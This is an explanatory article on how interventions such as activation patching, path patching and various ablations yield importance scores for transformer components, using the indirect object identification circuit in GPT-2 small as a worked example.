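# How interventions measure the importance of circuit components in language models

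## Transformer components, circuits and interventions

A component importance score estimates how much one internal part of a language model contributes to one of the model's behaviours. Researchers obtain it by changing what that part computes, letting the rest of the model run as usual, and measuring how much the output changes. In mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a neural network's internal computations produce its behaviour, researchers use these scores to find the few parts, among hundreds or millions, that account for a behaviour such as copying a name or comparing two numbers. The score also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the original computation, the choice of prompts and the state of the rest of the model.

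### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. To predict the next token, it computes a number called a logit for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. This sum is the same for every token, so the difference between two tokens' logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 0 makes the tokens equally likely, and a difference of 2 makes the first about 7.4 times as likely as the second.

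Most current language models are transformers, which process the tokens in a stack of layers. Much of the work on components relies on an account of this design by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the model holds a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector starts as the embedding, which stands for the token and its position, and each layer then adds further vectors to it. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum out for a standard transformer:

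residual stream after layer L = embedding + all attention outputs of layers 1 to L + all MLP outputs of layers 1 to L

A layer's attention output is a sum with one term for each attention head. A head carries information from one token position to another. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at this and every earlier position, and how well the query matches each key determines how much weight that position gets. The head then takes the weighted average of a third set of vectors, the values, and adds a linear transformation of the result to the stream at the current position. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes each number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the size of the stream. The entries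 of the longer list are the block's neurons.

After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream at the final position into logits. This step is linear, apart from a normalisation that rescales the stream beforehand, so the difference between two logits can be split into direct contributions from each component. Suppose that on some prompt the embedding contributes 0.2 to the difference, head A 2.0, a later head B 1.5 and a later MLP block −0.7, for a total of 3.0. Deleting head A would not necessarily leave 1.0, because head B and the MLP block took their input from a stream that contained A's output and may compute something else without it. Measuring A's total contribution therefore requires changing A and running the model again.

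### Nodes, edges and circuits

Each component takes its input from the sum of all earlier outputs, so the output of a head in the second layer can reach a head in the tenth directly. This makes the model a directed graph. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines the nodes as the model's components, with an edge from one node to another when the output of the first is a direct input to the computation of the second. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, for a total of 156 components. With the embedding as a source and the logits as a destination, the graph has 11,611 edges, or 32,491 if each head's query, key and value inputs count separately.

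The researcher decides what counts as a node. Heads and MLP blocks are the usual choice, and the models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 of them. With individual MLP neurons as nodes instead, the count rose to between 229,376 and 350,208. Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so some researchers work with learned features. A feature is usually a direction in activation space (a particular combination of many numbers in the activation vector) whose strength tracks one concept and affects the related behaviour. One way to find such directions is with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary.

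Any of these units at a single token position can also count as a node, which makes the graph much larger. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

A circuit is a subgraph, usually small, that is responsible for some behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, make this testable by defining a circuit's output on a prompt as the model's output after they knock out every node outside the circuit. Li and Subramani select nodes and include the edges between them, whereas other methods select edges one at a time. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" as an operational term because the resulting subgraph depends on how the graph is defined, how edges are selected and how fit is measured.

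### Why recording an activation is not enough

The simplest way to study a component is to record its activation, the vector it outputs on a given prompt, and look for information in it. Researchers often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activation. A successful probe shows that the activation contains the information, but the rest of the model may not use it. It can also be hard to distinguish what the model had learned from what the probe learned during training.

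*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes information that can be decoded from a representation from information that later computations actually decode, and cites language models that encode linguistic properties their training task did not require. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes direct evidence for this difference from amnesic probing, a 2021 method in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed the information that a probe had found in the activations and then measured the model's behaviour. How well a probe could decode a property was a poor predictor of how much the model's behaviour depended on it.

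A probe's accuracy in decoding information from activations doesn't show how much those activations affect the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) tested this in vision transformers that count objects. Probes could read the count accurately from some final-layer activations, although replacing those activations no longer affected the answer. Replacing middle-layer activations did flip the answer, but probes recovered little from them. The sizes of these effects may differ in language models, but probes have the same limitation there.

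### Interventions

An intervention directly tests whether a model uses an activation. Researchers write it as do(activation := value), a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causality. The expression M(x | do(n := v)) is the output of model M on prompt x when the researcher replaces the activation of node n with v. The model runs as usual until it reaches n, then computes everything that depends on n from the new value. If the output changes, something downstream depended on the difference between the old activation and v. If the output stays the same, either nothing downstream depended on that difference or later components compensated for the change, which researchers call self-repair.

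Setting n to v keeps the prompt the same and changes only n and whatever depends on it. Collecting prompts on which n happens to equal v would not isolate n, because those prompts would differ from the others in wording and meaning, and many other components would differ along with n. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any number of interventions, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

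The value v can be zero, n's average activation over many prompts, or the activation that n had on another prompt. The last option is called activation patching and needs a pair of prompts. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a matched version in which the right answer has changed or disappeared. The researcher runs the model once on each prompt to record the activations, then runs it again on one of them with n's activation replaced by the one recorded on the other. The replacement activation can go from the corrupted run into the clean one (noising) or from the clean run into the corrupted one (denoising).

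### A running example: indirect object identification

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences of this kind:

When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to

The right next token is "Mary", the indirect object. John is the subject and occurs twice. A simple procedure solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. For a corrupted partner, Wang and colleagues put three unrelated names into the same sentence frame, for instance:

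When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to

This corruption keeps the grammar intact but leaves no single name as the obvious recipient. Another makes Mary the giver ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"), so the right answer becomes "John". Every name, place and object in the data is one token long, so the two prompts in each pair line up position by position.

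The output measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts, but its mean probability was only 49% because the model also assigns probability to other continuations.

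The circuit that Wang and colleagues found has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting at zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
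| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the attention of the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" as well, but lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Do little in the intact model and take over when the name movers are missing, so their individual scores are low |

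Name movers and negative name movers have similar attention patterns but opposite effects on the answer, so anyone who looked only at where these heads attend would group them together.

Wang and colleagues used path patching, which changes single edges, to find out which heads feed which. The technique takes a head's activation from the corrupted prompt but sends it only to a chosen receiver, while every other head keeps its original activation. They found that the S-inhibition heads act through the queries of the name movers.

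In one of their patching experiments, they replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with those from a sentence with the first two names swapped ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"). The right answer to both sentences is "Mary", but the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now favoured "John" on average. When the second sentence had random names in the original arrangement, the difference fell only to 2.45. The name movers evidently rely on these heads more for the position of the first "John" than for the name itself.

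The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues did not focus on. Knocking out any single MLP except the first left performance good, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer destroyed it. The 26 heads therefore describe how attention moves the names around but do not fully account for the computation.

### History of the methods

Causal mediation analysis separately measures a cause's direct effect and its indirect effect through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Pearl described this way of splitting an effect in 2001, before it was used on language models, with an example that Vig and colleagues retell. A drug gives some patients a headache, they take aspirin for it, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

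In 2020 Vig and colleagues applied this to language models, with neurons and attention heads as the mediators. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure the indirect effect of one neuron, they kept the sentence about the nurse and set the neuron to the value it took in the sentence about the man. This method is now called activation patching. In a similar experiment on pronouns with GPT-2 small, intervening on ten heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

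Two years later, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a related method, causal tracing, to look for where a model retrieves facts. They ran the model on altered prompts and restored activations from the unaltered prompts. Barez and colleagues give an example of the kind of claim this produced: that a particular MLP block retrieves knowledge about Paris. They caution that such an analysis can find one real pathway and miss others.

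Wang and colleagues assembled their circuit by hand in the same year, working backwards from the logits. This was slow and did not scale well to larger models or many behaviours. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated the search with a program called ACDC, which goes through the graph and removes the edges that change the output least when patched. ACDC must rerun the model for each edge it tests. Several later methods avoid this by using gradients to estimate the effects of all edges together.

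## Turning an intervention into an importance score

An intervention changes the model's logits, and an importance score reduces that change to one number per component. The score depends on which prompts the model runs on, which output the researcher measures, and how they combine the results across prompts.

### From three runs to one number

Suppose the clean prompt is the sentence in which John gives Mary a drink, and the corrupted prompt makes Mary the giver. The output measure, Y, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in every run, even though the right answer to the corrupted prompt is "John". To score one head, the researcher takes these steps:

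1. Run the model on each prompt, then a third time on one of them with the head's activation from the other, and record Y for all three runs.
2. Subtract to find how much the replacement changed Y.
3. Divide by the difference between the clean and corrupted runs, if scores from different prompts or tasks need a common scale.
4. Repeat for other prompt pairs and combine the scores.

The subtraction depends on the direction of the patch:

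noising score = Y(clean run) − Y(clean prompt, head set to its corrupted activation)

denoising score = Y(corrupted prompt, head set to its clean activation) − Y(corrupted run)

In both cases a positive score means that the head supports the behaviour. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Mary" | Logit of "John" | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.0 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Corrupted | 13.8 | 16.3 | −2.5 |
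| Noising | 16.8 | 13.9 | 2.9 |
| Denoising | 14.6 | 15.6 | −1.0 |

The noising score is 3.5 − 2.9 = 0.6, and the denoising score is −1.0 − (−2.5) = 1.5. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the denoising score like this:

normalised score = (Y(patched) − Y(corrupted)) / (Y(clean) − Y(corrupted))

The example gives 1.5 / 6.0 = 0.25, so the head's clean activation restored a quarter of the gap between the two prompts. For the noising run, the same formula gives 5.4 / 6.0 = 0.90, which is the share of the gap that remained after the patch, so the normalised noising score is 1 − 0.90 = 0.10. Normalised scores usually lie between 0 and 1, but they are negative for a component that works against the answer and exceed 1 if a patch shifts the output by more than the full gap.

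Normalising becomes unreliable when the clean and corrupted outputs are close together. Suppose a second prompt pair has a gap of 0.5 and a noising score of 0.25, so its normalised score is 0.5. The mean of the two normalised noising scores is 0.3, but dividing the mean score by the mean gap gives 0.13. The results differ because averaging the normalised scores gives each prompt pair equal weight, while dividing the means gives more weight to pairs with a large gap.

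The method works with any output that is a single number. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (models that rate how good a response is), applies it to the rating. The library takes clean activations from the response people preferred and corrupted activations from the one they rejected. Noising is the default, and a normalised effect of 1.0 means that patching one component removed the whole difference between the two ratings.

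Each component needs its own patched run for each prompt pair. Scoring the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on 500 prompt pairs takes 78,000 patched runs, plus 1,000 unpatched runs. Scoring token positions separately multiplies the number of patched runs by the number of positions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026), which applies the denoising formula to models that control robots, describes the amount of computation as the method's main drawback.

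Papers differ in the sign of their scores and in their names for the two patching directions. Wang and colleagues report the change in the logit difference after a patch, so their most helpful heads have the most negative values. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, write "clean → corrupted" for denoising, because the activation moves from the clean run into the corrupted one. They also advise against the name "causal tracing", which some researchers use for denoising in general and others only for the version that corrupts the prompt with random noise. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses "noisy-to-clean patching" for noising. To compare two papers, a reader has to check which prompt the patched run used and which output the researchers subtracted from which.

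### Necessity and sufficiency

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. A toy model shows how far apart the answers can be. Two heads, a and b, each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the model combines them in one of three ways:

| Model output | Clean | Corrupted | After noising a | After denoising a | Noising score of a | Denoising score of a |
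|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, a + b) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a × b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a + b | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With min(1, a + b), either head is enough. Noising one head has no effect because the other still supplies the 1. Both heads therefore get a noising score of 0, and a researcher who discarded every component with that score would lose the whole mechanism. With a × b, both heads have to be active, so corrupting either one breaks the output and restoring only one does nothing. The two scores agree in the last row, where each head adds its contribution regardless of the other.

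Whether a component is necessary or sufficient depends on the state of the rest of the model. A noising score of 0 means the component is unnecessary when everything else is clean. A high denoising score means the component's clean activation is sufficient when the rest of the model starts from the corrupted prompt and later components can respond to the patch.

A clean activation also carries the results of earlier clean computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer detects the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone fully restores it, since the neuron's clean activation already reflects both words, but denoising the head alone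 has no effect because "Peace" is still missing from the corrupted prompt. Denoising can thus find one complete layer of a circuit and miss the components that feed into it.

Noising and denoising scores show similar disagreements in GPT-2 small. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) scored all 144 attention heads both ways on 1,000 pairs of indirect object sentences, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Name mover head 9.9 had the highest denoising score, 2.575, but ranked twelfth by noising, with a score of 0.294. Induction head 5.5 ranked second by noising but had a denoising score of 0.020. The difference between a component's two scores is an interaction term, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model.

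Noising is now the more common choice, so the usual searches are most likely to miss components that can stand in for one another. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) score edges and call the three rows of the table OR, AND and ADDER gates. They argue that noising finds every edge of an AND or ADDER gate, while denoising finds every edge of an OR or ADDER gate. Under noising, a search that removes edges one at a time usually keeps one edge of an OR gate, because the last edge becomes necessary once the others are gone. A method that scores all edges at once in the intact model finds none of the OR gate's edges.

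Chen and colleagues therefore search for edges by both noising and denoising. They assign edges found only by noising to AND gates, those found only by denoising to OR gates, and those found by both to ADDER gates. The two searches must be equally strict, because if one keeps more edges than the other, some ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. In the circuits they examined, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, and AND gates joined paths for different functions that the task needed together.

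### Total and direct effects

Noising and denoising let every later component respond to the patch, so they measure a component's total effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the direct effect as the change in the output when the component's activation changes and all the others keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change that reaches the output through later components.

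For the direct effect on the logits, one ordinary run is enough. Each token has a vector in the final matrix, and a component's contribution to the token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the component's output. Direct logit attribution applies this to the difference between two tokens:

direct contribution = (component's output, rescaled) · (vector for "Mary" − vector for "John")

The rescaling is the final normalisation, fixed at its value from the original run so that all the components' contributions add up. The result is the direct effect of replacing the component's output with zero. For a corrupted replacement, the researcher subtracts from this result the contribution the corrupted activation would make.

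In the earlier example, head A contributed 2.0 of a logit difference of 3.0. Suppose that deleting A changes head B's contribution from 1.5 to 0.4 and the MLP block's from −0.7 to −0.1. The embedding still contributes 0.2, so the logit difference falls to 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.5, and A's total effect is 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. Of this, 2.0 is direct and 0.5 is indirect. The indirect effect is the 1.1 drop in B's contribution minus the 0.6 rise in the MLP block's.

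A component can matter a great deal without any direct effect. The duplicate token heads act at the position of the second "John", but the model's prediction comes from the last position, so these heads affect the answer only through later attention heads.

McGrath and colleagues compared the total and direct effects of every attention layer and MLP layer in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers. The two effects were poorly correlated except in the late layers, and early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers partly compensated by changing their outputs. Direct logit attribution therefore does not reliably predict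 the effect of an ablation.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to measure the effect of one component on another. The researcher first records every head's activation on both the clean and corrupted prompts. The researcher then runs the clean prompt with the sending head set to its corrupted activation and all other heads held at their clean ones, and records the input that arrives at the chosen receiver. In a final run on the clean prompt, only the receiver gets this altered input, and everything after it responds normally. If the receiver is the logits, the final run is unnecessary.

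Wang and colleagues found the name movers and the negative name movers this way, with the logits as the receiver. They held only the other heads fixed and let the MLP blocks respond, so their "direct" effect is broader than the one McGrath and colleagues define.

Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. Head A may affect the output only through head B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A's signal and strengthens or weakens it. Noising A changes the output in both cases, but patching just the direct path from A to the logits changes it only in the second.

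Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of paths. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to the stream:

output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path through the network. To find out whether f1 uses the output of f0, the researcher replaces only the x in the f0 that feeds into f1 with another input. Patching f0 as a node would also change its direct contribution to the output, which would mix the two effects.

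They used this to test an explanation of induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLP blocks. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. One hypothesis was that the heads' value inputs depend only on the embedding of the token they copy. When the researchers corrupted every other path to those inputs, the hypothesis explained 64.1% of the heads' effect on the model's loss, on a scale where 0% means it does no better than assuming the heads are irrelevant. When they also left intact the paths from the same token through the first layer's heads, the figure rose to 86.2%. The induction heads evidently get the token's identity from the first layer's output as well as from the embedding.

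### Choosing the output measure

Zhang and Nanda compared three output measures in 2023, when papers on activation patching used different ones without much discussion. The logit difference compares two chosen answers. Probability looks only at the right answer. KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens with the distribution from the clean run:

D(clean ‖ other) = sum over all tokens of P(clean) × ln(P(clean) / P(other))

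KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The KL version of the denoising score is the corrupted run's divergence from the clean run minus the patched run's divergence from the clean run, so it is positive when the patch brings the model closer to its clean behaviour.

The main test denoised each head of GPT-2 small on 500 indirect object sentences. The corrupted prompts replaced the second "John" with "Mary", and a head counted as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. The logit difference and KL divergence detected both negative name movers, but probability did not detect head 11.10. "Mary" had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The effect of 11.10 was −0.022, and the threshold was −0.027. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability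 of "Mary" fell to 0.0005 and probability detected neither negative head, while the logit difference still detected both.

In the main test, probability and the logit difference each detected only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first two names instead, almost all the techniques found all three, so the misses came from the choice of prompts rather than the measure.

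Probability also distorts the size of positive effects. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 99% to only 99.9%. The same contribution therefore looks large near the middle of the range and negligible at the ends. Log probability avoids this problem at the low end but still flattens out as the probability approaches 1. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so a component that supplies part of the evidence scores zero unless removing or adding its contribution changes that answer, in which case it can receive all the credit.

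The logit difference is close to linear in what each component adds to the residual stream, but it ignores changes that affect both tokens' logits equally. If a patch lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 5 each, the difference stays the same even if the model no longer predicts a name. This is sometimes an advantage, because a head that raises the logits of all names equally doesn't help choose between them. A patch can also raise the logit difference merely by disrupting the model. The model strongly favours "John" on the corrupted prompt, so the disruption may lower the logit of "John" and look like a partial restoration of "Mary". Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

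KL divergence responds to changes in the probability of any token, including many that have nothing to do with the task. Under noising, it also hides the direction of an effect. Removing a name mover and removing a negative name mover both push the output away from the clean distribution, so both heads get a positive score. This is useful when the aim is to reproduce the model exactly, because a circuit that leaves out the negative heads can appear to perform better than the full model when scored by logit difference alone.

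Later work has not settled on one measure. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and they trust the logit difference most where the measures disagree. Chen and colleagues report both KL divergence and accuracy because KL divergence can give too much weight to irrelevant words. If the task has a clear right and wrong answer, the logit difference is the best default for finding components, with KL divergence as a check for effects on other tokens.

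### Combining scores from many prompts

A score from one prompt pair describes only that pair, so researchers usually combine many. The rule they use can change which components look important, as these invented cases show:

| Score on each prompt | Mean | Mean absolute value | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 on half, −2 on half | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| +0.5 on all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +5 on one in ten, 0 on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
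| −1 on all | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A head that always favours the name mentioned first would produce the scores in the first row. It helps when Mary comes first and hurts when John does, so its mean score is 0 even though it strongly affects every prompt. The mean absolute value reveals this effect but discards the sign, so it cannot distinguish helpful components from harmful ones. It also counts noise as importance. A component whose scores switch randomly between +0.3 and −0.3 gets 0.3 and outranks one that contributes a steady 0.2. The median resists a few extreme prompts but misses a component that matters only occasionally.

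Kramár and colleagues average absolute values because they found frequent cancellation across indirect object prompts. They measure it with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of scores| / sum of |scores|

The ratio is 0 when all the scores have the same sign and 1 when they cancel completely. Scores of +3 and −1 give 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Reporting it next to the mean shows whether a small mean comes from weak effects or from opposing ones.

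Researchers can also use cancellation deliberately. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine a study of how a model compares the sizes of animals. If the data contains every question once with "bigger" and once with "smaller", a component that just boosts common words helps on one version and hurts on the other. Averaging the signed scores cancels that component's contribution and leaves the contributions of components that deal with size. Averaging can also make a poor explanation look good, because errors in opposite directions cancel too.

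Scores can also cancel within a single prompt, when a method adds up a component's effects at different token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes this for edges, and also shows that adding across positions can rank the edge with the highest score at one position below edges with moderate scores at many positions. The loss from cancellation is sometimes small. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who scored edges in circuits for repeated text, found that 7–13% of the total absolute score cancelled across positions. Little cancelled because most of the score was concentrated at the position of the prediction.

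Some rules are designed for a particular kind of importance. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) scores learned features on several phrasings of the same fact. It divides each score by the median for that phrasing and discards features that change in opposite directions on different phrasings. It then combines the m remaining scores with a power mean:

combined score = ((score₁^ρ + … + score_m^ρ) / m)^(1/ρ)

Setting ρ = ½ favours features that recur across phrasings, while ρ = 2 favours features that respond strongly to any one phrasing. A feature that scores 1 on each of four phrasings has an overall score of 1 with either setting. A feature that scores 4 on one phrasing and 0 on the other three has an overall score of 0.25 with ρ = ½ and 2 with ρ = 2.

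## Choosing what replaces the component's activation

A component's score also depends on the activation that replaces its own. Setting a head's output to zero removes both the information it carried about the current prompt and whatever it adds on every prompt. Another replacement might remove only the information about the current prompt, so the two experiments can give very different scores for the same head.

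### Kinds of ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the replacements in common use and propose a new one, optimal ablation. Each suits a different question:

| Ablation | What replaces the activation on prompt x | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | How does the model behave if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | The component's average activation over the task's prompts | How much does the behaviour depend on how the component's output varies between prompts? |
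| Resample | Its activation on another prompt, drawn at random from the same task | How does the model behave if the component's output belongs to a different prompt? |
| Matched counterfactual | Its activation on the corrupted partner of x | How much does the behaviour depend on the component's response to the detail that differs between the two prompts? |
| Gaussian noise | Its own activation plus random numbers from a normal distribution | How well does the behaviour survive if the activation becomes less precise? |
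| Optimal | The constant that keeps the model's output closest to normal | How well can the rest of the model do without information about x from this component? |

The noising experiments described so far are matched-counterfactual ablations. Wang and colleagues also knocked out heads by replacing a head's activation with its mean over the corrupted prompts, which is a mixture of two types of ablation.

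Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the current prompt, and partial otherwise. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. A matched counterfactual is partial because the corrupted prompt shares most of its words with the clean one. In the example about Mary and John, the replacement activation still reflects the store, the drink and the sentence frame, so the score measures only the importance of information that depends on the names. Gaussian noise is also partial, since weak noise leaves most of the information in place, and the circuits found can change with the strength of the noise.

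Even a total ablation can leak information if the researcher computes the replacement value carelessly. Li and Janson averaged activations over 20,000 prompts, separately at each token position except the late ones, which they pooled. Otherwise, at a position that only the longest prompt reaches, the average would be that prompt's own activation. For zero ablation, they did not change the activations of the padding token at the start of every prompt. These activations are the same on all prompts, and heads may attend to the padding token when no other token gives a strong match.

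### The same information, different losses

Suppose a head outputs 10 + s, where the signal s is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. The later layers subtract 10, so the model outputs s. The loss is the squared difference between the model's output and s, so the intact model has a loss of 0.

| Ablation | Head's output | Model's output | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −10 | (121 + 81) / 2 = 101 |
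| Mean | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Resample | 11 or 9 at random | +1 or −1 at random | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |
| Matched counterfactual with s reversed | 10 − s | −s | 4 |
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ | 10 + s + noise | s + noise | σ² |
| Optimal | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove the same information, because each makes the head's output independent of s, but their losses are 101, 1 and 2. The loss is 100 higher under zero ablation than under mean ablation because the later layers still subtract the 10 that the head no longer supplies. It is 1 higher under resample ablation than under mean ablation because resampling supplies the wrong signal half of the time, which is worse than supplying no signal.

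Li and Janson use "deletion" for the harm from losing information about the prompt and "spoofing" for the harm from whatever the replacement inserts. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or the replacement can conflict with the other components and produce a state that never occurred in training. They illustrate this first form of spoofing with a model that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of 50%, for a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the component gets its activation from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 100% and the divergence is infinite.

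The mean works well in the table because the later layers are linear. Suppose instead that a head outputs +1 or −1 equally often and the later layers square it, so the intact model always outputs 1. The mean is 0, a value the head never produces, and substituting it gives an output of 0 and a loss of 1. Substituting a constant of 1 gives a loss of 0, which is the right score because the sign of the head's output doesn't affect the model's output.

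### Optimal ablation

In the notation introduced earlier, optimal ablation replaces the activation of node n with this constant:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over prompts x of L(M(x | do(n := a)), M(x))

L measures how far the ablated model's output is from the intact model's. Li and Janson use KL divergence as L on language tasks. The component's score is the average loss when a* replaces its activation. There is no general formula for a*, so they start from the mean activation and improve it by gradient descent.

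They argue that a measure of importance should compare the intact model with the best it could do without the component. If two replacements both remove all the component's information, but one gives a loss of 2 and the other a loss of 1, the lost information cannot explain the difference.

Optimal ablation has the lowest loss of any total ablation. Let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the activation. Optimal ablation uses the constant a* that minimizes g, so its loss is no higher than that of zero ablation, which is g(0), or mean ablation, which is g at the mean. Resampling draws a at random, independently of the current prompt, so its loss is an average of values of g, none of which is lower than g(a*). The proof doesn't cover matched counterfactuals, because their replacement depends on the prompt.

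Li and Janson measured the difference on the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using indirect object sentences. The table shows the median component's loss under optimal ablation as a share of its loss under each other method. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the matched-counterfactual ranking, where 1 would mean the same order.

| Method | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual |
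|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over corrupted prompts | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this estimate, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the median component's loss under mean ablation and nearly nine tenths under zero ablation. For a researcher looking for a circuit, the ranking of components matters more. Zero ablation ranks them quite differently than the matched prompts do, while optimal ablation produces a ranking close to theirs without needing any pairs.

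The choice also affects the version of causal tracing that corrupts a prompt by adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". Li and Janson ran this on GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, first with noise and then with an optimal constant in place of the noisy embeddings. The average probability of the right answer was 30.6% on the intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. With noise, restoring the attention outputs of five neighbouring layers at the last token recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability, and windows centred on the middle layers (15 to 23) recovered 7.0% on average. With the constant, the peak rose to 42.6%, at layers 30 to 34, and the average for the middle layers fell to 1.7%, so the constant separated the layers more sharply. However, Li and Janson fitted the constant separately for each component they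 restored, to maximise recovery, and this may explain part of the higher peak.

Optimal ablation doesn't measure the part of a component's output that is the same on every prompt. If the head in the worked example always output 10, its optimal ablation loss would be 0, even though deleting it would raise the loss to 100. Zero ablation is the right test of whether the model can run without the head. When the loss is KL divergence, the optimal ablation score also doesn't show the direction of the effect.

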